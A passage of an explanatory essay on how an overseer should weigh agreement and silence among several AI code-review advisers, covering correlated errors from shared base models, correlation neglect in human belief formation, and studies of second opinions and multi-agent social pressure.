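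The same approach extends to larger panels. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026), a study of how to combine a model's readings of many documents, points out that an adviser's silence is also evidence. In its example, adapted here to code review, each adviser reports a real problem 90% of the time and a nonexistent one 20% of the time, and 20% of changes have a problem. If two of three advisers report a problem, the chance that it exists is 39%. If two of six do, the chance is 0.1%, although the number of reports is the same.

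These figures assume independent errors, and correlated silence is much weaker evidence. If the three extra advisers always give the same answer as each other, their silence counts only once, and the chance is about 7%. If they also copy the adviser that was already silent, their silence adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 39%. Wu therefore discounts sources that share an origin instead of counting them as independent confirmation. An overseer needs to apply the same discount to advisers that share a base model, whether or not they report a problem.

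### Do people allow for shared errors?

People often treat related opinions as if they were independent, a mistake that economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied it by having experiment participants estimate an unknown number from computer-generated signals. Some received independent signals, while others received messages that partly repeated one another because several of them averaged the same signal with a new one.

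Suppose the four underlying signals are 80, 40, 40 and 40. Their average is 50, which is the best estimate if all four are equally reliable. A participant in the second group sees the first signal and three messages that each average it with one of the others, so the participant sees 80, 60, 60 and 60. Averaging these numbers gives 65, because the first signal counts for 62.5% of the total instead of 25%. To do better, the participant has to recover the original signals.

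Many participants' beliefs swung too far towards the repeated signal. The strength of the bias varied widely between people. Most had the mathematical skill to solve the problem but approached it the wrong way. Drawing participants' attention to the underlying signals improved their beliefs considerably.

The engineer's task is harder in one respect, because the participants knew exactly how the messages overlapped, while she has at best a rough estimate of how often her advisers err together. Her problem also includes shared training, which she can't see in the answers, whereas theirs involved only repeated information. The experiment therefore suggests she would probably overrate agreement between advisers, but doesn't measure by how much.

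In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people received an AI model's recommendation together with a second opinion from another person or another AI model. With either kind of second opinion, they relied less on the AI's recommendation when it was wrong, but also when it was right. If people could choose when to ask another person for a second opinion, in some cases they relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

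Agreement between several AI systems can also put pressure on people. In *Multi-Agents Are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, keeping the content of the conversation the same. Participants who talked with several agents felt more pressure to agree, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. Since the content was the same, the larger shift came from the number of agents.

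Both studies examine how people respond to the number of opinions and to conflict between them. They don't test whether people give more weight to agreement between different model families than to agreement between copies of one model, as they should if the families' errors overlap less. An experiment could show participants the same unanimous verdict and vary only what they learn about how often the advisers have made the same mistake before. Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that this information would help if it is prominent, and that seeing the names of three different companies could mislead people if they take the names as proof of independence.
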